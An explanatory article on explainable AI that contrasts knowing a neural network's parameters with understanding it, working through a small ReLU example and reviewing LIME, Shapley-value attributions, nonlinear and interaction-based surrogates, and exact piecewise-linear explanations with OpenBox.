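# Local surrogate explanations and holistic understanding of trained neural networks

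## Why is knowing every parameter of a network not the same as understanding it?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another, such as the pixels of a photo into a score for each thing the photo might show. What it computes depends on its parameters, which are called weights and biases. Engineers choose the general shape of the function and then run a training procedure, which adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs on a large set of examples come close to the desired ones. Nobody picks the final values by hand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how these models learn but leave open what they learn.

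Explainable AI tries to make the results of neural networks and similar models intelligible. Much of the field's work consists of post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce after training for models that were not designed to be readable. A common kind uses a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs and that people read in its place. A local surrogate imitates the network only around one input, and critics argue that even many such explanations leave the network as a whole unexplained. Whether they are right depends on what it means to understand a network. Understanding must require more than having all the information about a network, because people already have that information, including the value of every parameter.

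*Understanding understanding (2020)* writes a network as y = N(x, W), where x is the input, W the parameters and y the output. Anyone with the network's file can read every value in W and write out the whole function. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) starts from the fact that these values and the network's layout together determine what it will do on every possible input. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. Yet in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) report that neither they nor anyone they know feels they grasp how these networks do their processing.

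### A network small enough to read

A network consists of layers of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a bias and passes on the result. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In many networks, they also apply the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. So ReLU(0.5) is 0.5 and ReLU(−0.5) is 0. Without a nonlinear step like this, stacked layers could be replaced by a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

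Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units. Unit A computes ReLU(x1 − x2), unit B computes ReLU(x2 − x1), and the output adds them:

output = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) = |x1 − x2|

The network has nine parameters: four weights into the hidden units (1 and −1 for A, −1 and 1 for B), two weights out of them (both 1) and three biases (all 0). If x1 is 0.7 and x2 is 0.2, unit A returns 0.5, unit B gets −0.5 and returns 0, and the output is 0.5. If the inputs are swapped, A returns 0 and B returns 0.5. Unless the inputs are equal, exactly one unit is on, and it returns the gap between them. A reader can therefore work out from the nine numbers, with a little arithmetic, that the network computes how far apart the inputs are.

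The phrase is more useful than the list of parameters. Someone who has it knows that swapping the inputs or adding 0.1 to both doesn't change the output, and that the output can't exceed 1. None of these facts appears in the list. The phrase also omits details that don't affect the function. For example, the list changes but the function stays the same if we double the weights into unit A and halve the weight out of it, or if we swap units A and B.

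### What goes wrong with billions of parameters

Large networks are hard to understand partly because there is too much to look at. Besides being small, the two-unit network had two properties that made it easier to understand. Each hidden unit's value measured something the reader already understood (how much one input exceeds the other), and those meanings combined into something with a short name. Other networks need not have either property.

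Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, imagines the number 0.42 appearing at neuron 456. The calculations behind it may each be simple, but in Demichelis's view so many of them intersect that it is impossible to know what 0.42 means. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because researchers have found single neurons that track quotation marks or brackets in a text, as Barez and colleagues recount in their history of the field. However, they found these neurons by observing their activity as the network ran, and could not have identified them from a single value like 0.42.

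Lillicrap and Kording question whether a short description of a trained network exists. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can be unbeatable with three rules. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go, and any handful of rules would leave out much of the skill. A network that plays Go well has to reflect the complexity of Go. A network with human-like knowledge of objects would be even harder to describe briefly, because so much of that knowledge is brute fact. Their example is that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often in the hands of children or clowns, which nobody could derive from a principle. They also cite attempts to shrink networks that classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Those attempts did not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and people can't understand the shrunken networks either.

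On the other side, *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks (2022)* acknowledges that a satisfying description isn't guaranteed, but argues that it is reasonable to expect some description more compressed than a list of every weight and activity value. This is probably true, but it is a weak claim, because a 100,000-parameter copy of a network with millions of parameters would satisfy it without helping anyone understand the network. A useful description must be short enough for a person to grasp and accurate enough to use. The ImageNet result counts only somewhat against finding one, since it concerns compressing a network into a smaller network rather than into human concepts.

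Lillicrap and Kording also mention that humans may never understand such a network but that a future AI might. By late 2026, people were trying something similar. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 raw weights of a small game-playing network, with no tools, and it named the game (Breakout) with 99% confidence. It got four out of four such networks right, according to Honnibal (2026), *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. So it can be possible to get from parameters to a short description even for networks with far more than nine parameters.

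How far this goes beyond human ability is disputed. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that each input corresponded to a square of the game's grid. Three lines of Python turn the first layer of weights into a heatmap from which a person could guess most of the games. Honnibal adds that Astra analysed a language network with 7.2 million parameters by writing Python programs, not by reading the raw numbers.

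In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each, but withheld the class names. Claude was good at arithmetic on the weights, and worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. It was less good at identifying what the outputs represented. It mistook a classifier that sorted satellite photos with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos. It correctly found a feature that favoured output 4, but labelled that output "frog" when the actual class was trees.

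Ahmed also renumbered the outputs of a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of vehicles and animals. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them by the collection's usual order and got all nine pairs it interpreted wrong. Most of these tests were single runs, and Claude had no calculator, so they don't show what a better-equipped reader could do. But they show that a reader can have every parameter and a partly correct account of the structure without knowing what the network is about. Even the description "how far apart the inputs are" leaves this out, because the nine parameters don't reveal whether x1 and x2 are, for example, the temperatures of two rooms.

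### Opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined this kind of predicament, originally for computer simulations, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and can go away.

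Humphreys's definition of opacity depends on which elements of a computation are relevant, and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, thinks this creates a dilemma. If the elements are large stages of the computation, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, so the simulation isn't opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it's doubtful that each one matters. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the definition to neural networks and take the relevant elements to be robust patterns that underlie the system's behaviour and bear on what the person wants to find out. On this reading, a network can be completely opaque to someone who has all of its parameters.

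Beisbart also objects that knowing the elements might not be enough, however one picks them. Suppose a super-scientist, Susan, knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still not grasp how one step depends on another, or be able to work out what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Suppose Susan also has the two-unit network and a table of a million runs. One row is 0.7, 0.2, 0.5, 0, 0.5 (the inputs, then units A and B, then the output). She could know the whole table by heart without noticing that A and B are mirror images. Beisbart proposes to call a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This suits neural networks better than Humphreys's version does, since we can easily know what a network computes without understanding it.

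Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that parameters and activations (the values that units take on a particular input) are neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation. They are not sufficient because someone still has to summarise them and put them in context. Sarkar compares the three-body problem in physics, where Newton's equations completely govern the motion but yield no general formula for where the bodies will be. They may not be necessary because they may sit at the wrong level of abstraction. Engineers model much fluid flow with equations that ignore molecules. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point, that a record of every molecule in a glass of water would be a "mountain of computer tape" in which no one would recognise turbulence or temperature.

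Knowing every parameter doesn't seem sufficient for understanding a network, because the parameters determine its behaviour without explaining it. Whether that knowledge is necessary depends on the question. Someone can find that the two-unit network computes |x1 − x2| just by plotting its outputs. The plot won't show whether the network uses units A and B, four units that share the work, or some other method. Understanding how a network reaches its answers requires some facts about its inside, even if single parameters are the wrong facts. Many surrogate methods, including LIME, the best known, use no such facts.

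### Explaining a decision and understanding a system

Surrogates differ in the range of inputs they are meant to cover. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning (2020)* defines a local surrogate as one that approximates the model within a neighbourhood of a single input. A global surrogate covers the whole range of inputs, such as a decision tree (a nested set of yes/no questions) trained on the network's predictions. "Local" is a loose term, as *Understanding surrogate explanations (2021)* acknowledges, because the neighbourhood can depend on geometric distance, membership in a class of images, or whatever measure of closeness the user chooses. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's over the inputs it is meant to cover, so a fidelity score means little to someone who doesn't know what those inputs are.

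Near the input (0.7, 0.2), the formula x1 − x2 is a surrogate that matches the two-unit network exactly. It also gives a decent explanation of the output, which is 0.5 because x1 exceeds x2 by 0.5. Raising x1 a little would raise the output by the same amount. At (0.2, 0.7), the same formula gives −0.5 where the network gives 0.5, and raising x1 a little *lowers* the network's output. A reader who mistook the explanation of one output for a description of the network would be wrong on half of all inputs. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) warns that a local explanation covers one segment of a model and can mislead people who don't know where the segment ends.

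One segment is often enough. A person refused a loan wants to know what counted against her and what she could change. The bank will use the same model on thousands of future applicants, so it needs more than a collection of such answers. It needs holistic understanding, which means knowing how the organisation of a trained network produces its behaviour in general, including on new inputs. The term comes from Kästner and Crook, who add that holistic understanding is compatible with taking a system apart. The organisation of the two-unit network is easy to state. Unit A handles the inputs where x1 is larger, unit B handles those where x2 is larger, and the output adds the two.

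### Four tasks

It's hard to tell whether anyone has holistic understanding of a network, because people can feel that they understand a thing and be wrong. A more practical approach is to ask what the understanding lets them do. Versatile understanding is understanding that serves four tasks:

1. predicting the network's behaviour on new inputs;
2. saying what would change an output;
3. finding a fault that nobody has named;
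4. altering the model predictably.

Prediction and saying what would change an output both have a basis in philosophy. Beisbart draws on the philosopher Alison Hills, for whom understanding why something happened includes being able to infer how the result would differ if the causes were slightly different, and how the causes would differ if the result were. Finding faults and altering a network are closer to what an engineer wants. Lillicrap and Kording value a compact description because it helps people build variants, and they hold that any language meant to describe trained networks should let people write a powerful network directly, without training one.

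Someone who knows how units A and B fit together can do all four. They can predict that the inputs 0.9 and 0.3 will give 0.6, and that moving the inputs further apart will raise the output. If training had gone slightly wrong and left unit B computing ReLU(0.9·x2 − x1), a person who knows that A and B should mirror each other will spot the 0.9 without being told where to look. They will also know that the output must be too low whenever x2 is larger (at (0.2, 0.7) it is 0.43, where it should be 0.5). Finally, they can alter the network predictably, since doubling the outgoing weight of a correct unit B doubles the output when x2 is larger and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

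In bigger networks, being able to work out what a network has learned doesn't guarantee being able to repair it. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave AI models 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters, with strict limits on running the networks. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 out of 1 on reading tasks, such as working out from the weights what a small network had learned to do, but 0.571 on the nine repair tasks it attempted. When the network to be repaired was a language model, none of the AI models came close to a fix that ordinary gradient-based fitting could find. The three Claude models tested also had to distinguish repairs that were merely hard from those that were impossible because the network had never learned the relevant knowledge. They scored about 0.5, roughly the same as guessing.

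## How does a local surrogate model explain one prediction?

The best-known method for building local surrogates is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. "Model-agnostic" means it works with any model a person can run, even one whose parameters are secret. LIME changes the input in many ways, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results.

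### LIME step by step

Suppose a network rates film reviews, and someone wants to know why it gave a high score to "Her acting never fails to impress" (a sentence from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*). LIME takes five steps:

1. It describes the input with simplified features, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). In a text these can be the words, so the review becomes six ones. In a photo they can be patches of similar neighbouring pixels, with grey in place of an absent patch.
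2. It creates thousands of perturbed samples, which are copies of the input with some features removed at random. One might be "Her acting fails to impress".
3. It runs the network on each sample and records the output.
4. It gives each sample a proximity weight, so that a copy missing one word counts for more than a copy missing five.
5. It finds the linear formula, using only a few features, that best matches the recorded outputs.

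That formula is the surrogate. Its coefficients form a feature attribution, which is a score for each feature that states its contribution to this output. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the network and g is a candidate surrogate from some family G, such as linear formulas. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, Ω(g) measures how complex g is, and "argmin" picks the g that makes the sum smallest. For linear surrogates, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the samples:

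L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is a sample in the form the network takes as input, and z′ is the same sample written as ones and zeros. The proximity weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weight is 0.37 at distance σ and 0.02 at 2σ.

In the original version, Ω is zero if the formula uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more, so it only limits the formula's length. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose K features with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

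"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges two weaknesses of the method. The simplified features may be unable to express what the network responds to. For example, no set of image patches can explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photo "retro". The network may also be highly nonlinear even near the input, in which case no linear surrogate will be faithful. A user can detect this problem by checking how well the surrogate fits the samples.

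Suppose the network scores the film review 1 with both "never" and "fails" present, −1 with only one of them, and 1 with neither. If the copy with neither word is far enough from the original to be ignored, the best linear formula is −3 + 2·never + 2·fails. It fits the other three cases perfectly, but it gives both words positive weights, as if they were praise. With both words removed, the formula gives −3, while the network gives 1. Kang and colleagues describe this kind of error in methods that score words one at a time.

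### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models that people could interpret directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten features for any one review, and compared LIME's explanations with the features the model used. LIME found over 90% of these features on average. This is good evidence that the method works in simple cases, though a large network rarely depends on only ten words.

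The studies with people used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, partly because of words unrelated to religion. "Posting", a word from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the "Atheism" class. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of web pages about religion. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

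The researchers tested whether people without machine learning expertise could use explanations to tell which version of a classifier was better. They recruited 100 people online for each explanation method and showed each person explanations of six documents, with up to six words highlighted per explanation. Most people chose the better classifier. They did so more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes, but they did well with that method too.

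In another study, people looked at explanations of the worse classifier's predictions and marked words it should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Ten people took part in the first round. In each of the next two rounds, five new people worked on each classifier from the round before. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the participants knew that those pages existed.

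In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. It was a logistic regression on features from Google's Inception image network, trained on 20 photos in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. It learned to label an animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the photo. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow.

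| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change was large, but some of it may have come from the second look, since no comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations. The study shows that explanations helped students notice a fault that the researchers had planted in a small classifier. People have sometimes misread this result. For example, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) cites the study as showing that current deep networks distinguish wolves from huskies mainly by snow.

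### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

LIME's user has to choose a distance and a kernel width, and there is no obviously right choice. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed replacing these choices with a rule from game theory. The rule is Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. To explain a prediction, Lundberg and Lee treat the features as the players and the network's output as the winnings.

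The rule needs a number v(S) for every set of features S, which stands for the output when only those features are known. Most networks can't run with inputs missing, so something has to take their place. One option is to fill the gaps with values from background data, many times over, and average the outputs. Now start with no features known and reveal them one at a time, noting how much each one changes v. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders in which the features could appear:

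φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features and |S| is the size of S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before feature i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores and a starting value sum exactly to the output (local accuracy). A missing feature scores zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present, its score doesn't fall (consistency).

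Computing the values exactly means evaluating v for 2^M sets, which is over a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of sets, using the same regression as LIME. It drops the complexity term Ω and replaces the proximity weight with:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

Here |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. With four features, sets of one or three have a weight of 1/4 and sets of two have a weight of 1/8, so a sample with almost everything removed counts as much as one with almost nothing removed. LIME's weights favour samples close to the original input, whereas KernelSHAP is local only in the sense that it explains one input.

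Lundberg and Lee tested whether Shapley values match human intuition by asking people to divide credit in two small problems. In the first, 52 people read about three men who together earned $5 because the best scorer got five questions right. The other two got four and none. Shapley values assign the men $3, $2 and $0. In the second, 30 people explained a sickness score that was 5 with a fever or a cough alone but only 2 with both. The most common human answers agreed with Shapley values much more than with LIME or a third method. This suggests that people find the Shapley rule for dividing credit fair. It is weaker evidence that the scores help anyone understand a network, since the participants already knew exactly how each model worked.

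### Two explanations of one output

The two-unit network from the previous section, which computes |x1 − x2|, shows how different the two kinds of explanation can be. It outputs 0.6 at the input (0.8, 0.2).

When inputs are numeric, users of LIME often perturb the values instead of removing features. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes a typical setup that makes 200 samples by adding random noise to the input and uses a kernel width of 0.1. With that width, the surrogate for (0.8, 0.2) depends almost entirely on samples where x1 is larger than x2, because the nearest point where the two are equal is about 0.42 away. The output for all of those samples is x1 − x2, so a least-squares fit gives x1 a weight of +1 and x2 a weight of −1.

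For the Shapley values, let the background be the uniform distribution from which the inputs come. With neither input known, the average output is 1/3. If only x1 = 0.8 is known, the average is (0.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.34, and if only x2 = 0.2 is known, it is also 0.34. With both known, the output is 0.6. The value for x1 is the average of its two possible changes:

φ₁ = ½ · [ (0.34 − 0.333) + (0.6 − 0.34) ] = 0.133

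By symmetry, φ₂ is also 0.133. KernelSHAP's regression gives the same result. Its surrogate must equal 1/3 with no inputs and 0.6 with both, so the two scores must sum to 0.267. It must also come as close as possible to 0.34 for each input alone, and these two cases have the same weight, so the scores are equal.

The linear fit therefore gives x2 a negative score while the Shapley values give it a positive one, and both are correct. The linear fit describes what happens if an input changes slightly, and raising x2 slightly from 0.2 would lower the output. The Shapley values divide up the difference between this output and the average output. Knowing that x2 is 0.2 helps explain why the output is above average, since 0.2 is near one end of the range and far from most values that x1 could take. Someone who wants to raise the output needs the linear fit, and could lower the output by mistake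 if they took the positive Shapley value as a reason to increase x2.

Shapley values also change with the background. Instead of averaging over many values, a user can fill the gaps with one fixed reference input:

| Explanation of the output 0.6 | x1 | x2 | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight linear fit | +1 | −1 | Effect of a small increase in each input |
| Shapley values, uniform background | +0.133 | +0.133 | The rise from the average output, 0.333 |
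| Shapley values, reference (0.5, 0.5) | +0.3 | +0.3 | The rise from an output of 0 at the reference |
| Shapley values, reference (0, 0) | +0.6 | 0 | The rise from an output of 0 at the reference |

In the last row, x2 scores zero because its two effects on the output cancel. Raising x2 from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.2 while x1 is still 0, but subtracts 0.2 once x1 is 0.8.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every feature attribution depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report which ones they made. If x1 and x2 were the temperatures of two rooms in the same house, it would also matter how someone filled in the second temperature. They could draw it from all the houses in the data, or only from houses where the first room is about as warm. The two options give the same Shapley values when the inputs are independent, as they are in the original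 example, but can give different ones otherwise.

### Why go local at all?

A linear surrogate for the whole two-unit network would be useless. Over all inputs, the best linear fit to |x1 − x2| has zero weight on both inputs and always returns 1/3, because the output falls and then rises as x1 increases and a straight line averages out the two trends. Near (0.8, 0.2), however, a linear formula matches the network exactly.

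*Understanding surrogate explanations* describes a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage, where coverage is the size of the region the surrogate is meant to describe. A simple surrogate of a complicated model can't be faithful everywhere. Its user can accept more complexity (|x1 − x2| is exact for every input, but it isn't linear) or less coverage, as LIME does. But an explanation that holds only in a tiny region is of little use, so for the same complexity and fidelity, more coverage is better.

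The paper's experiments show how much the choice of region can matter. In one, a small network separated two interlocking crescents of points. The researchers drew circles of different sizes around one input, took 2,000 points from each circle and fitted a logistic regression to the network's predictions for them. With the largest circle, the first feature had a positive coefficient. As the circles shrank, the coefficient became negative and fidelity improved, until both stabilized. A user who saw only the surrogate from the largest circle would have been wrong about the direction of that feature's effect near the input. The researchers therefore recommend trying a range of sizes.

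Many people probably use their software's default size, which in LIME is a kernel width of ¾√n, where n is the number of features. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) argue that this is too wide to count as local. They measured the root mean squared error, or typical gap, between a surrogate's probabilities and those of the model it imitated. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, LIME's error was 0.219 with a width of 0.1 but 0.985 with the default. Always answering 0.5 would be more accurate, since its error could never exceed 0.5.

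### Surrogates that are not linear

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants of LIME that researchers have proposed to fix its low fidelity and its instability (explanations tend to change between runs). Recent work often replaces the linear formula with something more flexible.

Shrestha and colleagues use a formula whose slope can change at chosen values of a feature, and they sample directly from the neighbourhood of the input instead of sampling widely and then weighting the samples. Across five datasets and three types of model, their method's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average. However, an earlier method called LEMON, which improves the sampling but keeps the linear formula, had an error 47% lower than LIME's. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the better sampling rather than the more flexible formula.

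Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a decision tree whose yes/no splits are gradual, so that training can adjust all of them together. They report fidelity as R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than always guessing the average output. These are five of their eight datasets:

| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
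|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat the linear surrogate on every dataset except Ames Housing. Perhaps the more important finding is how poor the linear surrogates were. On six of the eight datasets their R² was below 0.56, so they left more than 44% of the variation in the network's behaviour near the input being explained unaccounted for. Even the best surrogate for Digits and Wine missed over 40%.

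*SymTorch* (2026) uses symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula. Its surrogates were much more faithful than LIME's on eight datasets, though the tests covered only five inputs from each. This approach could in principle return |x1 − x2| for the two-unit network, without losing fidelity or coverage.

For language models, the main problem is that words affect each other. An interaction term, which counts only when several features are present together, can capture this. The formula 1 − 2·never − 2·fails + 4·(never and fails) fits the earlier film review example exactly and shows that each word is negative alone but the pair is positive. Shapley values hide this because they split the interaction equally between its members, so each word gets −2 + 4/2 = 0. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proves that Shapley values split interactions this way in general.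 It fits formulas with interactions and converts them back into Shapley values, which makes the estimates more accurate. The result is still one score per feature, so the reader can't see the interactions.

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, searches for the few interactions that matter among hundreds of words, and keeps them in the explanation. The researchers masked random parts of each text and measured how well each surrogate predicted the language model's output:

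| Text | SPEX (R²) | LIME (R²) | SHAP (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Multi-article questions, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |

A negative R² means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Kang and colleagues don't find SHAP's results surprising, since Shapley values have to sum to the model's output only for the complete text. The test is also somewhat unfair to LIME, because random masking typically removes about half of a text, while LIME gives most weight to samples with much less removed.

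The same researchers used SPEX to study an error by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, and asked whether it was true that "You should not pull the lever". It wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two appearances of the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between those two words and the words "pulling" and "lever". This fits the researchers' suggestion that the model was responding to the famous version of the problem, though an interaction among four words doesn't prove it.

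These gains require longer explanations and more computation. SPEX needed between about 16,000 and 43,000 runs of the language model per text in the main experiments. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by fitting a large set of small decision trees to the model's outputs, then extracting the interactions from the trees. Its surrogates were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than linear ones. They needed about 200 coefficients to stay that faithful, many of them for combinations of words, whereas the people in the 2016 experiments read explanations of six or ten words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and that it is unclear how much understanding people can get from them.

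## What do exact local explanations computed from the parameters show?

LIME and similar methods run a network many times and fit a linear formula to its outputs, but the fit is often poor. If the hidden units are ReLUs, a short calculation from the parameters gives, without any fitting, a linear formula that matches the network exactly around a chosen input.

### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

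For any one input, each ReLU is equivalent to multiplying by 1 if the unit is on or by 0 if it is off. With those multipliers fixed, the layers combine into a single weighted sum.

For a network with one hidden layer, let W₁ be the matrix of weights into the hidden units and b₁ their biases, and let W₂ and b₂ be the weights and bias of the output. Let D be a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on, and zeros everywhere else. Then:

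output = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

The first bracket on the right contains the coefficient of each input, and the second is a constant. A deeper network has one D for each hidden layer, and its coefficients are the product of all the weight matrices with the Ds in between.

In the two-unit network that computes |x1 − x2|, the rows of W₁ are (1, −1) for unit A and (−1, 1) for unit B. W₂ is (1, 1), and the biases are zero. At (0.8, 0.2), A is on and B is off. Setting B's entry in W₂ to zero leaves (1, 0), and multiplying by W₁ gives (1, −1), so the formula is x1 − x2. At (0.2, 0.8), only B is on. The same steps give (0, 1), then (−1, 1), so the formula is x2 − x1.

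The calculation also shows where each formula stops applying. Unit A is on when x1 > x2, and the formula x1 − x2 holds for all of those inputs. They form an activation region, a set of inputs on which the same hidden units are on. Each unit contributes one linear inequality, so every region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. The tight LIME fit at (0.8, 0.2) also found coefficients of +1 and −1, but it did not show that they change sign once x2 exceeds x1.

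### OpenBox

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, turned this calculation into a method called OpenBox. It runs the network on the training examples and records which hidden units are on. For each new pattern, it computes the linear formula and the inequalities that bound the region. The formula's coefficients explain the decision, and those of the inequalities explain why the input belongs to that region.

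The researchers compared OpenBox with LIME on small networks that distinguished ankle boots from bags, or coats from pullovers, in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images. On 600 test images from each pair, OpenBox's formulas matched the networks' predictions exactly, as they do by construction. LIME's surrogates were somewhat inaccurate for boots and bags and very inaccurate for coats and pullovers, and some of the probabilities they predicted fell outside 0 to 1. For about half of the images, OpenBox gave the same explanation for the image and its nearest neighbour, because both were in the same region. LIME's explanations of neighbouring images were much less similar.

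The extra accuracy had some practical value in another test. Chu and colleagues blanked the pixels that each method ranked highest, and the network's predictions changed more with OpenBox's pixels. The difference was larger for images of boots and bags, where the network's probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Small changes to those images therefore barely moved the probabilities, which left LIME little variation to fit.

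Exact coefficients can still be hard to read. Those of the coat network looked cluttered, but those of a second version, trained to favour few weights and no negative ones, clearly showed the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers. The second version's test accuracy was almost the same (86.7% compared with 86.8%). But this approach requires training the network differently, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

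In the second version, a single region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so one "local" explanation describes nearly everything this network does. The region's linear formula classified 89.4% of those images correctly. The network seems to have learned a better linear formula than an ordinary logistic regression, which got 84.7% of the full set right. The network's formula would get 88% right even if it were wrong about all 126 remaining images. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network sets aside a few awkward images so that a linear formula can separate the rest, but this result means that can't be the main reason for its success.

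### How many regions there are

That depends on having few regions that matter. A network with N ReLU units has 2^N conceivable patterns of on and off, though many of them can't occur. In the two-unit network, for example, A and B are never on together. OpenBox found far fewer patterns than the maximum in the networks trained without constraints:

| Network | Hidden units | Conceivable patterns | Patterns found |
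|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points in a plane | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 |
| Boots and bags | 10 | 1,024 | 78 |
| Coats and pullovers | 10 | 1,024 | 23 |

OpenBox only records regions that contain an example it has seen, so the true numbers may be higher.

For a network with n₀ inputs and one layer of n₁ hidden units, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the maximum number of regions as the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n₁, i) for i from 0 to n₀. With two inputs, the maximum is 4 regions for two units and 56 for ten. The two-unit example has only two regions because both of its units switch along the same line. Deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters. Strictly, these are linear regions, in each of which the network computes one linear function. Several activation regions can share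 a function, so there are always at least as many activation regions as linear ones (*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, 2019).

Counting the regions of a trained network takes a lot of computation. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counted them for networks with 22 hidden units that recognise handwritten digits, using an optimisation solver on a machine with 40 processors. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) concludes that such counts won't be practical without faster methods.

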